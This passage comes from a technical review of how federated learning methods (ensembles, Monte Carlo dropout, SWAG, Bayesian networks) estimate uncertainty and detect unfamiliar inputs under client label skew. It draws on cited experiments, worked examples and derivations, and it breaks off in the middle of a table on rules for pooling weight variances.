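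The rotation has a practical limit because adding models leaves less training data for each. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of models from 40 to 80 on MNIST, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 98.17% to 97.98%, and the average entropy of the members' predictions rose from 0.18 to 0.20. They tested accuracy, including with two classes per client, but not OOD detection.

### Federated dropout and federated SWAG

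Monte Carlo dropout needs almost no change for federated training. All clients train with the same drop rate, the server averages their weights, and each client then runs the global model several times with dropout on. Communication is the same as in FedAvg.

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, gets its set of networks from the path that the weights follow late in training. Starting from a network that already works well, it continues training and keeps two running averages for each weight $\theta_i$, one of its value and one of its square. These give a mean and a variance:

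$$\bar\theta_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_{i,t},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_{i,t}^2-\bar\theta_i^2 .$$

At test time SWAG draws each weight from a normal distribution with this mean and variance. One set of draws makes one network, and several sets make an ensemble. The federated version works as follows:

1. The clients and server run FedAvg for every round except the last.
2. In the last round, each client records $\bar\theta_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ for all its weights as it trains.
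3. Each client sends both lists to the server, which doubles the upload for that round.
4. The server averages the means, averages the variances, and returns both.
5. Each client draws networks from the resulting distribution.

Step 4 leaves out the between-client variance, as FedAvg does when it averages batch normalisation statistics. This has little effect if the clients' means are close, as they should be after a short round of training on similar data.

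### The experiment

Linsner and colleagues used 20 clients. Every ensemble had four members except the one made of 20 local models. For MNIST, they trained a small fully connected network and took OOD images from KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 and took OOD images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Neither OOD dataset resembles any client's data. They ran each MNIST experiment ten times and each CIFAR-10 experiment five times, starting from new random weights each time.

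The two experiments averaged weights at very different intervals. Between averages, clients made ten passes through their data on MNIST, over ten rounds, but only 0.064 of a pass on CIFAR-10, over 3,125 rounds. If the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were split evenly, each client had 2,500, and 0.064 of a pass in batches of 16 is ten steps. Clients with similar data can hardly drift apart in ten steps, so averaging their weights should lose very little variance.

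Averaging this often would use a lot of bandwidth outside a simulation. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so at four bytes each a client would upload about 140 gigabytes over the course of training. The frequent averaging may also have put SWAG at a disadvantage. If the last round was as short as the others, each client estimated its means and variances from about ten steps. DLR, whose platform offers SWAG, advises that the intervals between averages must be long enough for training to reach a steady state.

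Linsner and colleagues scored every image by predictive entropy and by predictive variance, and calculated an AUROC for each score. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. A single network run once has no variance between predictions, so it has only an entropy score.

| Method | Accuracy, trained with dropout | Entropy AUROC, trained with dropout | Variance AUROC, trained with dropout | Entropy AUROC, trained without dropout | Variance AUROC, trained without dropout |
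|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 86.6% | 0.924 | – | 0.742 | – |
| 20 local models | 72.7% | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.468 | 0.648 |
| Four global models | 89.0% | 0.937 | 0.804 | 0.776 | 0.719 |
| Four servers, fixed assignment | 83.4% | 0.860 | 0.740 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Four servers, random assignment | 86.7% | 0.920 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.704 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.3% | 0.913 | 0.714 | – | – |
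| Federated SWAG | 87.1% | 0.924 | 0.807 | 0.749 | 0.708 |

Four global models gave the best detection, but their entropy AUROC was only 0.013 above that of one global model, and the reported variation between runs was 0.009 for the ensemble and 0.011 for the single model. The gain on MNIST was clearer, from 0.909 to 0.927, with variation of 0.004 or less. Four servers with random assignment, an ensemble that needs fewer resources, roughly matched one global model on both datasets.

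### Variance detects less than entropy

On CIFAR-10, every method with a competitive entropy score did much worse when scored by variance. The score fell from 0.937 to 0.804 for the four global models and from 0.913 to 0.714 for Monte Carlo dropout. One global model run once, which gives no measure of disagreement, beat every variance score in the table. In their abstract, Linsner and colleagues recommend ensembles and dropout for detecting OOD data but do not mention this result, although disagreement is the signal that these methods add.

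A likely reason is that the networks often spread their probabilities over the same diseases when an image is unfamiliar. Suppose four networks are given an X-ray of a collapsed lung, and each assigns a probability of 50% to pneumonia and 50% to tuberculosis. The predictive entropy is 0.69 and the variance between networks is 0. Now suppose that for an ordinary tuberculosis X-ray, three networks assign 100% to tuberculosis and the fourth assigns 100% to pneumonia. The entropy is 0.56, and the variance averaged over the three diseases is 0.125. The collapsed lung is therefore the more uncertain image by entropy but the less uncertain by variance.

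A second test by Linsner and colleagues in the same study fits this explanation. It measured how well the scores separated wrong predictions from correct ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Variance was almost as good as entropy, with 0.868 against 0.891 for the four global models and 0.849 against 0.880 for Monte Carlo dropout. Disagreement was therefore much more useful for detecting mistakes on familiar kinds of images than for detecting unfamiliar kinds.

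The gap also appears without federated training. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) tested a deep ensemble trained on pooled CIFAR-100 images, with SVHN again as the OOD set. Total uncertainty gave an AUROC of 0.872, and the epistemic part alone gave 0.850. This gap of 0.022 is much smaller than the 0.133 for four federated global models, but the training sets also differ. Linsner and colleagues did not train an ensemble on pooled data for comparison, so we cannot tell from their results whether federated averaging widened the gap.

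Variance did better than entropy in a few cases. One was the four global models on MNIST, which scored 0.931 with variance and 0.927 with entropy, the two highest scores on that dataset. The others were ensembles whose members were trained on little data, where both scores were poor.

### Where the gain from dropout comes from

Linsner and colleagues report that Monte Carlo dropout improves OOD detection on both datasets. For CIFAR-10, they compare it with a global model trained without dropout, which had an entropy AUROC of 0.742. Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout during both training and testing, so this comparison combines two effects. Their table also includes a global model trained with dropout but run once with all units active, which separates these effects. Training with dropout raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.924. Sampling at test time then lowered it slightly to 0.913, a difference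 about the size of the variation between runs.

Training with dropout also raised the AUROC more than using an ensemble did. Without dropout, going from one global model to four raised it by only 0.034. One reason may be that dropout improved the classifier overall, since accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. The learning rate may also have contributed, because Linsner and colleagues tuned it separately for each method, and the networks trained with dropout used 0.1 instead of 0.01. The rise in AUROC from 0.742 to 0.924 therefore combines the effects of dropout and the higher learning rate.

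On MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout raised the entropy AUROC from 0.909 to 0.920 but reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 96.8%. It also lowered the AUROC for identifying wrong predictions from 0.968 to 0.948. The study did not test an MNIST network trained with dropout but run without it, so the cause of the gain in entropy AUROC is unknown.

DLR describes Monte Carlo dropout as adding dropout layers to a network that has already been trained. Linsner and colleagues did not test that procedure. If most of the benefit comes from training with dropout, anyone who adds it to an existing model to get an uncertainty score would miss most of that benefit.

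The evidence for ranking dropout above SWAG is also weak. In their abstract, Linsner and colleagues favour ensembles and dropout for detecting OOD inputs, but in their conclusion they recommend federated SWAG for its accuracy and ease of use. With entropy as the uncertainty measure, SWAG scored 0.924 on CIFAR-10, higher than Monte Carlo dropout and equal to a single global model trained with dropout. On MNIST, SWAG scored 0.918, slightly higher than the global model, and Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.920.

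### Isolated clients have too little data

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of 20 local models was 14 percentage points less accurate than one global model, even though every client had the same mix of classes. Linsner and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of data each client sees. Out-of-distribution detection was also better when each model learned from more images. With an even split, each local model learned from 2,500 images, and the local ensemble's entropy AUROC was 0.679. The AUROC was 0.860 under fixed assignment, with 12,500 images per model, and 0.937 for the ensemble of global models, which each learned from all 50,000. The local ensemble had the most members, so a shortage of members does not explain its poor results.

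Without dropout in training, the local ensemble's entropy AUROC was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. It tended to be more uncertain about ordinary CIFAR-10 images than about house numbers. Linsner and colleagues found that, when trained with dropout, the local models generally produced the highest entropy of all the ensembles on ordinary test images, for both correct and incorrect predictions. Such high entropy on ordinary images leaves little room for OOD images to score higher.

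On MNIST, a much easier task, the local ensemble nearly matched the global model, with an entropy AUROC of 0.899 against 0.909. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.1%, so about 3,000 digits per client were almost enough for this task. How well isolated clients can detect OOD inputs therefore depends on how much data the task requires. Under label skew, their models also lack whole classes, which these experiments do not cover.

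### Partial tests with unlike clients

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with all its methods and both scores on clients with non-identical data. *FedEE* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It compares one global model, Monte Carlo dropout with five passes, and an ensemble of five global models, all scored by predictive entropy. The three health datasets it uses divide naturally among clients: motion-sensor recordings from eight people, skin images from six sources, and heart sounds from six databases.

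Zhang and colleagues compared how well each method identified wrong predictions, and no method did best on all three datasets. Dropout did best on the motion recordings, with an AUROC of 0.817 against 0.788 for the ensemble and 0.769 for the single model. The ensemble did best on heart sounds, with 0.871 against 0.847 for dropout and 0.772 for the single model. On skin images, the ensemble and the single model tied at 0.804, and dropout scored 0.790. For OOD inputs, they report an AUROC only for their own method (0.825, on motion data), so whether ensembles or dropout detect OOD inputs better remains open.

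*Federated Learning with Uncertainty and Personalization via Efficient Second-order Optimization* (2024) compares the entropy scores of FedAvg and two Bayesian methods on OOD inputs, but includes neither ensembles nor dropout. *Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (2026) applies Monte Carlo dropout to ten clients with Dirichlet $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, but tests its response to wrong labels and noisy images instead of OOD inputs.

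A DLR guide nevertheless recommends SWAG for heterogeneous data and refers readers to Linsner and colleagues. Their experiments cannot support that advice, because their clients all had the same data distribution. If the distributions differed, the clients' mean weights would also be further apart, so federated SWAG would leave out more between-client variance.

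## Disagreement among client models under label skew

When every client holds every class, the clients' networks all learn to sort images into the same diseases, but under label skew they learn different ones. The general hospital has no tumour images to train on, and the cancer centre has only tumour images. If each hospital trained alone, their networks would disagree about tumours, pneumonia and collapsed lungs alike, so you couldn't use their disagreement to tell that only the collapsed lung is new to the federation.

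### When clients share no classes

In the extreme case, $K$ clients of equal weight train alone, no two of them hold the same class, and each network gives probability only to its own client's classes. If client $k$ holds class $c$, no other network adds anything to that class's mean probability, so $\bar p(c)=p_k(c)/K$. With $C_k$ for the classes of client $k$, the predictive entropy is

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k\sum_{c\in C_k}\frac{p_k(c)}{K}\log\frac{p_k(c)}{K}=\log K+\frac1K\sum_kH(p_k).$$

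Subtracting the mean entropy leaves the mutual information:

$$I=\log K .$$

The formula does not depend on the input, so mutual information is the same for a typical tumour, a collapsed lung and a photograph of a cat. Its value is $\log K$, the maximum for $K$ equally weighted members. Every in-distribution image gets the same score as every OOD image, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. If the server weights the clients unequally, the constant becomes the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_k\pi_k\log\pi_k$.

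Variance does depend on the input, but in the wrong direction. Summed over the classes, it is

$$\sum_c\mathrm{Var}_k\big(p_k(c)\big)=\frac{K-1}{K^2}\sum_k\sum_cp_k(c)^2 .$$

The inner sum is 1 when client $k$'s network is certain and $1/m$ when it spreads its probability evenly over $m$ classes. Variance is therefore greatest for images where the networks are most confident.

### Five clients with two classes each

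Suppose five clients divide ten classes, two each. On an input from a known class, the network of the client that holds the class assigns it probability 1. The other four networks were not trained on that class, and each assigns 0.5 to each of its own two classes. The mean of the five outputs is 0.2 for the correct class, 0.1 for each of the other four clients' classes, and 0 for the first client's other class. On an input from an unknown class, all five networks split evenly over their own two classes, and the mean is 0.1 for every class.

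| Score | Known input | Unknown input |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 2.16 | 2.30 |
| Mutual information | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Variance, summed over classes | 0.48 | 0.40 |

These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured. Mutual information is $\log 5=1.61$ in both columns, and variance wrongly ranks the known input as the less familiar one. Only predictive entropy ranks the two inputs correctly, by a margin of just 0.14. The informed client's entropy differs by 0.69 between them, but that client contributes only a fifth of the average.

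The gap also disappears if just one of the five networks is fully confident on the unknown input, because that input's predictive entropy then falls to 2.16, matching the known input's. If uninformed networks are always fully confident, each assigns probability 1 to one of its own classes, and the mean gives 0.2 to each of five classes whether the input is known or not. Entropy is 1.61, mutual information is 1.61 and summed variance is 0.80 for both inputs, so no score computed from the mean or the spread can separate them. Ordinary networks are often this confident far from their training data, so this case is at least as realistic as the even split.

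Multiplying the clients' probabilities is an alternative to averaging them, but *Calibrated One Round Federated Learning with Bayesian Inference in the Predictive Space* shows that it gives systematically overconfident predictions. The paper proposes a blend of the product and the average, with a parameter β that the server tunes for calibration. In the five-client example, multiplication only works if every network gives some small probability δ to the classes it otherwise rules out, since a single zero would eliminate a class. If δ is the same everywhere, the normalised product approaches the average as δ approaches 0, for both the known and the unknown input, so blending the two adds little here.

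With evenly split networks, the separate predictions can still distinguish the known input from the unknown one, because the informed client's entropy is 0 for the known input and 0.69 for the unknown one. To use this difference, the server must identify which client to trust for each image. Weighting clients by how densely their data cover the region around the input is meant to do this.

### Overlapping classes and partial skew

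Real clients usually share some classes. We can see the effect of this overlap by arranging the five clients in a ring and letting each also hold the classes of its next neighbour, then of its next two neighbours, and so on. Informed networks are again certain, and uninformed ones split probability evenly over all the classes they hold. Predictive entropy on an unknown input stays at 2.30 at every level of overlap.

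| Clients holding each class | Entropy, known input | Mutual information, known input | Mutual information, unknown input | Variance, known input | Variance, unknown input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.89 | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When clients' classes overlap, predictive entropy detects unknown inputs much better, because more clients have trained on the class of each known input. Mutual information, which is useless without overlap, becomes misleading because it tends to be higher on known inputs than on unknown ones. Networks trained on a known input's class disagree with those that were not, whereas all the networks spread their probability over many of the same classes when the input is unknown, so their predictions are more alike.

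The result changes if uninformed networks are confident and each predicts a different class. With two clients per class, mutual information is then 1.33 on a known input and 1.61 on an unknown one, so the unknown input correctly scores higher. With all five clients holding every class, the values are 0 and 1.61, as one would hope from an ordinary deep ensemble. Whether disagreement helps under partial overlap therefore depends on how networks behave on classes they have not learned, and label skew does not guarantee either outcome.

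The three hospitals combine overlap and separation. When each trains alone, the general hospital's and the clinic's networks both sort images into pneumonia and tuberculosis, while the cancer centre's network can only predict "tumour". With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cancer centre's separation from the other two adds 0.33 to the mutual information on every image. The rest is 0.9 times the mutual information between the general hospital and the clinic, and only this part can vary from image to image.

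Clients may also hold a few examples of many classes, as they do under moderate Dirichlet skew. Suppose again that each client has two main classes, and that on a known input the four less informed networks assign 10% to the correct class and 45% to each of their own classes. Mutual information on the known input then falls to 1.33, which is correctly below the 1.61 on an unknown input. But if all five networks also assign 10% on an unknown input to the eight classes outside their own, spread evenly, mutual information there falls to 1.15 and the order is wrong again. Predictive entropy ranks the inputs correctly in both cases, at 2.09 for the known input and 2.30 for the unknown one.

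### An extra output for unfamiliar images

The $\log K$ result assumes that each network must divide all its probability among its own classes. *FedOS* (2022) relaxes this assumption by adding an "unknown" class to every client's model. A generative adversarial network, which learns to produce artificial images, generates examples for this class to represent classes the client may lack. One parameter sets the share of the training data made up of these examples, 60% by default, and another sets their weight in the loss.

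In the five-client example, suppose uninformed networks assign all their probability to this extra output. The mean for a known input then gives 0.2 to the correct class and 0.8 to "unknown", while the mean for an unknown input gives 1 to "unknown". For the known input, the server can now discard the four "unknown" predictions and keep the remaining one. However, the entropy of the mean is no longer a sensible uncertainty score, because it is 0.50 for the known input and 0 for the unknown one.

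*FedOS* aims to stabilise training, and it reports that the model struggled to achieve meaningful results when the clients' data were highly unbalanced. An extra output is most needed in that setting. *FedOpenMatch* addresses a federation whose unlabelled training data contain classes absent from the labelled data. It uses a one-vs-all classifier, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Separate decisions also let a network reject every known class, so networks trained on disjoint classes need not always disagree.

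### Client copies that stay alike

The arithmetic so far assumes that clients train in isolation. Under FedAvg, client models may instead disagree too little, because they all start each round from the same weights and may differ only slightly after local training. Their disagreement reflects the changes made in the latest round of local training.

Under label skew, local training is likely to shift each client's model towards that client's own classes. For example, if a global model separates two diseases, local training might raise the first disease's logit by 1 at one client and lower it by 1 at another. For an image where the global model's logit for the first disease is 4 higher than for the second, the two client models give the first disease probabilities of 99% and 95%, and their mutual information is 0.009. For an image where the global model's two logits are equal, the probabilities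 are 73% and 27%, and the mutual information is 0.11, about twelve times as high. But the global model's own entropy, 0.09 for the first image and 0.69 for the second, already separates the two images without the client models.

In *FedOSS*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2023) describe this similarity as an obstacle to their method, which needs clients to disagree. They note that averaging makes the clients' main classifiers so similar that, for almost any image, all of them would be correct or none would. They therefore give each client an extra classifier that the server never averages.

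Few experiments have measured how well an ensemble of client models estimates uncertainty. *Watch Your Head* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) includes such an ensemble as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly less accurate than the FedAvg model (60.1% against 61.5%) but had a lower calibration error (0.130 against 0.168). The reduction in calibration error was similarly modest on CIFAR-100, from 0.458 to 0.395, but large on Tiny-ImageNet, from 0.395 to 0.081. These figures do not show whether the clients' disagreement detects unfamiliar images, because a well-calibrated model can still have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

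### Several global models

A more direct solution is to train every ensemble member across the whole federation. In Fed-ensemble, the rotation scheme of Shi and colleagues, each model eventually trains on every class, so the members should not specialize in different classes.

Their theorem for very wide networks also shows what the disagreement would measure. At an input $x$, the variance across models is

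$$k(x,x)=\mathcal K(x,x)+\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}\mathcal K\Theta^{-1}\Theta(X,x)-2\,\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}\mathcal K(X,x).$$

Here $X$ is the set of all training inputs in the federation, and $\mathcal K$ is the covariance of the networks' outputs before training. $\Theta$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Where $\mathcal K$ and $\Theta^{-1}$ have no arguments, they are evaluated on $X$.

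If $x$ is a training input, the last term cancels the first two and the variance is 0. If $x$ is so unlike the training data that $\Theta(x,X)$ is close to 0, only $\mathcal K(x,x)$ remains, and the trained models differ as much as untrained ones. A tumour image would have low variance at any hospital because the cancer centre holds similar images. An image of a collapsed lung could have high variance if its kernel similarity to all the federation's images is low.

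In networks of ordinary size, strong label skew makes the theorem's assumption that the same weights fit every client's data less likely to hold. Part of the disagreement between members may also reflect the classes held by the clients that trained each one last. Shi and colleagues do show that the members are distinct solutions. On MNIST, a straight line between the weights of any two of the three members they plotted crosses a region of high loss.

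Their experiments on skew measure accuracy. With five models on CIFAR-10, they varied the number of classes per client:

| Classes per client | FedAvg accuracy | Fed-ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.2% | 71.5% |
| 4 | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 85.9% | 87.1% |
| 8 | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 87.9% |

The gain is largest under the strongest skew, which suggests that the members' errors differ more there. Errors that the members share remain after averaging and do not show up as disagreement. In a regression test with 50 clients holding two data points each, averaging 40 models instead of using one cut the prediction's variance between repeated runs from 0.050 to 0.004. The bias, which is the part of the error common to all runs, stayed at about 0.11.

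Koutsoubis and colleagues write that Fed-ensemble excels at uncertainty quantification on four image datasets, with and without skew, but the 2021 version of the Fed-ensemble paper contains no OOD test. The claim that Fed-ensemble's variance identifies unfamiliar inputs under label skew therefore rests on the theory for wide networks.

### Models sampled from a distribution over client weights

*FedBE* (2020) builds an ensemble from a single FedAvg run. After local training, the server fits a probability distribution to the clients' weights and draws ten new models from it. The distribution may be a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for each weight across clients. Alternatively, the server draws random mixing proportions from a Dirichlet distribution and averages the clients' weights in those proportions. (This use of the Dirichlet distribution has nothing to do with the α that controls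 label skew.)

The server then runs the ensemble on its own unlabelled images and trains one network to reproduce the averaged predictions, a step called distillation. That network becomes the next round's global model. *FedBE* finds that the clients' own models are overconfident, and it samples new models to look for better global ones.

The Gaussian version puts back into the ensemble some of the differences between clients that plain averaging discards. In a linear layer, the outputs of the sampled models have variance

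$$\sum_ix_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}_k(w_{k,i}).$$

Apart from the factor for the drop rate, this is the amount by which averaging the weights reduces dropout variance. It measures how much the clients' individual weights differ, but clients with different weights can still make the same prediction. Suppose an input has two features, each of strength 1. One client's weights are 3 and −1, and the other's are −1 and 3, so both output 2. The Gaussian treats the two weights as independent, each with variance 4, so the sampled models' outputs have a variance of 8 even though the clients agree.

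Distillation also removes the ensemble, since the new network learns only the averaged prediction. A hospital that wanted to measure the disagreement would have to keep the models sampled in the last round. Shi and colleagues suspect that distillation also lowers accuracy. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled data, FedBE reached 83.1% with distillation and 86.8% without it, against 86.4% for FedAvg and 88.0% for Fed-ensemble. They give no FedBE results for their skewed image splits. *FedBE* tests accuracy under two kinds of label skew but does not test OOD detection.

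### Several heads on a shared body

A classifier can also share most of its layers among ensemble members. Chen and colleagues divide the network into a body, which turns an image into features, and a projection head, which turns the features into class scores. Their method, Assembled Projection Heads (APH), works on a model that has finished federated training:

1. A client freezes the body and makes several copies of the head.
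2. It adds random noise to each copy, $\theta_{\text{init}}=\theta_{\text{head}}+10^{\lambda}\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is standard normal noise and $\lambda$ sets its size.
3. It trains each copy on its own data, with a randomly chosen learning rate.
4. For a new image, it runs the body once, runs every head on the result, and averages the predictions.

For a ResNet-50, ten heads add 2.4% to the cost of a prediction and a hundred add 24.5%.

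The method was motivated by a test of five ways of training a global model, including FedAvg. Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients by Dirichlet sampling. All five models had lower predictive entropy on OOD images and worse calibration than a model trained on pooled data. Retraining a single head on a client's own data brought the calibration error on familiar images below that of pooled training after one round, but hardly changed the entropy on OOD images. Chen and colleagues concluded that several different heads were needed.

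The OOD images were house numbers for the models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For Tiny-ImageNet, they came from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs outside the usual ImageNet classes. Using several heads clearly raised predictive entropy on these images, but the main evidence is a set of histograms for the first client, without an AUROC. Averaging randomly altered heads would tend to raise entropy on any image, so higher entropy on OOD images does not by itself mean better detection. The CIFAR-10 calibration results are somewhat reassuring, because they imply that entropy was low on most ordinary images. Accuracy was 90.2% and calibration error 0.036, so average confidence on ordinary images must have been between about 87% and 94%.

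Chen and colleagues vary the strength of label skew only for accuracy and calibration:

| Dirichlet α | FedAvg accuracy | FedAvg calibration error | APH accuracy | APH calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57.8% | 0.123 | 94.7% | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 59.8% | 0.162 | 90.0% | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.241 | 76.3% | 0.106 |

The paper states that stronger skew significantly harms the reliability of federated models, but in this table FedAvg's calibration error is lowest where the skew is strongest. The statement is based on a separate experiment. In the table, all ten clients take part in every round, and the error rose from 0.162 to 0.280 when only a fifth of the clients took part.

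APH becomes more accurate as skew increases because each client tests the model on its own test set. If that set has the same few classes as the client's training data, a head retrained on those data has an easier task. Retraining also limits what the ensemble can represent, because every head finishes its training on one client's images, even though the body has learned from the whole federation. At the general hospital, the heads would all train on pneumonia and tuberculosis, and might treat a tumour as unfamiliar or assign it to one of those two diseases. The heads also receive the same features, so if the body maps a collapsed lung to the features of pneumonia, every head may classify it as pneumonia, whereas separate networks might differ.

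### Using disagreement to learn what "unknown" looks like

Zhu and colleagues make the best case for using disagreement between client models under label skew. They use it during training, when the correct label is available, to find images near the edge of a known class, and they construct artificial examples of unknown diseases from those images. They don't use it to score new images.

Each client's model has a shared body, a main classifier and a personal classifier. The server averages the bodies and main classifiers as usual, but it collects the personal classifiers unchanged and sends the whole set to every client. A client then runs all $C$ personal classifiers on a training image $x$ with label $y$ and records the share that are correct:

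$$s(x)=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\mathbf 1\big[\text{classifier }c\text{ assigns }x\text{ to }y\big].$$

A score of 1 means the image is typical of its class, and a score of 0 means it lies outside the class's cluster. Zhu and colleagues assume that any image with a score in between is near a decision boundary. They move its features in the direction that most increases the classification error, $x\leftarrow x+\lambda\nabla_xL$, far enough that the features should lie beyond the boundary, and label the result "unknown". The main classifier has an extra output for this label.

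One client's artificial unknowns may not be varied enough, so each client sends the server the mean and covariance of its examples near each class. The server combines these into one Gaussian per class, whose covariance includes the between-client term. Clients then draw more unknowns from the low-probability regions of these Gaussians.

The experiments used blood cell images, gut endoscopy images and three-dimensional organ scans, with Dirichlet α at 0.5 and some classes withheld from all clients. In the endoscopy test, 16 clients trained on six classes. With three classes withheld, a baseline FedAvg model that used its class probabilities to detect unknown images recognised 2.8% of them, and FedOSS recognised 83.5%. With nine withheld, the rates were 9.3% and 66.2%. The baseline's low rates may partly reflect its threshold, since they were measured at a single threshold, whereas AUROC covers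 all thresholds.

Selecting boundary images by their disagreement score $s(x)$ worked better than treating all known images as material for the unknown class, even before moving their features. It also beat a method that measures how close a single model's probability for the correct class is to its probability for the strongest rival. With three withheld classes, overall accuracy was 9.0 percentage points higher than with that method, so disagreement between clients carried information that one client's confidence did not.

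This use of disagreement still requires clients to share classes. In the example of five clients with two classes each, only one personal classifier could be correct about any given image, so every correctly classified image would have $s=0.2$ and the method would count it as a boundary image. At α = 0.5 most clients share some classes, and Zhu and colleagues do not report results for stronger skew. They also warn about feature skew. If one hospital's scanner gives its images a distinctive look, other hospitals' classifiers may misclassify a typical pneumonia, and the method would use it to build an example of an unknown disease.

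## Dropout and Bayesian networks as label skew grows

Monte Carlo dropout needs only the global model, so it avoids comparing networks that have learned to recognize different diseases, but label skew can still affect it through the averaged weights. Fischer and colleagues measured this effect and compared dropout with a more elaborate Bayesian network, in which every weight is a probability distribution.

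### Three networks and four ways to divide CIFAR-10

Ten clients trained a ResNet-20 on equal amounts of CIFAR-10 data, divided in four ways. In the first, every client had the same mix of the ten classes. In the next two, the class proportions came from a Dirichlet distribution with α at 5.0 (mild skew) or 0.5 (stronger skew). In the last, each client had 2,500 images from each of two classes. Since CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, exactly two clients held each class.

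The first of the network's three versions was an ordinary ResNet-20. The second had dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional and linear layer, during both training and testing. The third stored a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubled the number of parameters to upload, and drew new weights from these normal distributions on every pass. It was trained with variational inference, which fits the distributions to the data while keeping them close to a fixed prior. Trained on pooled data, all three versions reached between 90.1% and 90.9% accuracy.

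In the federated runs, clients made either one local pass through their data per round, for 400 rounds, or five, for 200 rounds. The accuracies are means of three runs:

| Client data | Ordinary, one pass | Dropout, one pass | Ordinary, five passes | Dropout, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 87.66% | 89.19% | 90.74% | 91.16% |
| Dirichlet 5.0 | 85.78% | 87.45% | 89.06% | 89.53% |
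| Dirichlet 0.5 | 83.45% | 85.52% | 87.33% | 87.91% |
| Two classes per client | 51.45% | 47.20% | 48.50% | 44.90% |

With one local pass, dropout's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points between identical data and Dirichlet 0.5, then by another 38 points with two classes per client. Dropout was more accurate than the ordinary network in the first three data divisions and less accurate in the last.

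### Accuracy against data retained

Fischer and colleagues assessed the uncertainty scores by discarding the most uncertain test images and measuring accuracy on the rest. They repeated this with larger shares discarded. Suppose a model classifies eight of ten X-rays correctly. If its two errors are also its two most uncertain predictions, discarding the most uncertain 20% of the X-rays raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. If uncertainty is unrelated to errors, accuracy stays near 80% on average.

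Fischer and colleagues call a model with a rising curve "well-calibrated", but the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether probabilities match frequencies. The curve also uses no OOD images. It measures how well a score detects errors on familiar kinds of images, and dropout variance did much better at that task than at OOD detection in Linsner and colleagues' tests.

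The ranking used either predictive entropy or one of two parts of the predictive variance. With $\hat p_m$ for the vector of class probabilities from pass $m$ and $\bar p$ for the mean over $M$ passes, the parts are

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\hat p_m)-\hat p_m\hat p_m^{\top}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(\hat p_m-\bar p)(\hat p_m-\bar p)^{\top}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

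The diagonal of the epistemic part holds the variance of each class probability across passes, which is the Monte Carlo dropout variance.

When Fischer and colleagues discarded the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the dropout network's accuracy on the rest rose as expected, both with identical client data and in the two Dirichlet divisions. With two classes per client, the epistemic score worked poorly. The pattern was the same with five local passes. The results are shown as curves without a summary number, so it is hard to say how poor the score became. One possible cause is systematic error. If the global model labels most dogs as cats whichever units are dropped, the variance on those images is low and the errors stay among the retained predictions.

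*Federated Bayesian Neural Networks for Passive Sonar* (Loomis, 2023), a thesis from the same group, reports dropout variance for similar networks on CIFAR-10. With one local pass, the variance was 0.0311 on identical data, 0.0325 at Dirichlet 1.0 and 0.0323 at Dirichlet 0.5. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 81.8%, which means a third more errors. A hospital that monitored the average variance would have seen almost no sign that the model was worse. The variance might still have been highest on the misclassified images, since one figure per model does not show how the images ranked.

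All three values are below the 0.0406 of the dropout network that Loomis trained on pooled data. Too little training may explain this better than weight averaging, which shrinks dropout variance in a linear layer. If averaging were the cause, five local passes should lower the variance further, because the clients have more time to drift apart. With five passes, however, the variance on identical data was 0.0390, close to the pooled value.

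Neither study tested its dropout networks on images from outside CIFAR-10. *FedSDWC* (2025) trains under strong skew (Dirichlet α = 0.1) and reports good OOD detection, but it learns a causal model of the images rather than using dropout. The poor result with two classes per client is therefore a reason to distrust dropout variance under extreme skew, but it does not measure how many unfamiliar images dropout would miss.

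### Four rules for pooling a weight

A server can average the weights of dropout networks as it would those of any other network. When each weight is a normal distribution, the server also needs a rule for handling the variances. Let client $k$ send mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ for one weight, let $\omega_k$ be its share in the average, and let $\bar\mu=\sum_k\omega_k\mu_k$. Fischer and colleagues compared the rules in the table below, among others. The last column applies each rule to two equally weighted clients, one with mean 3 and variance 1, the other with mean −1 and variance 3.

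| Rule | Pooled mean | Pooled variance | Mean and variance in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive averaging | $\bar\mu$ | $\sum_k\omega_k\sigma_k^2$ | 1 and 2 |
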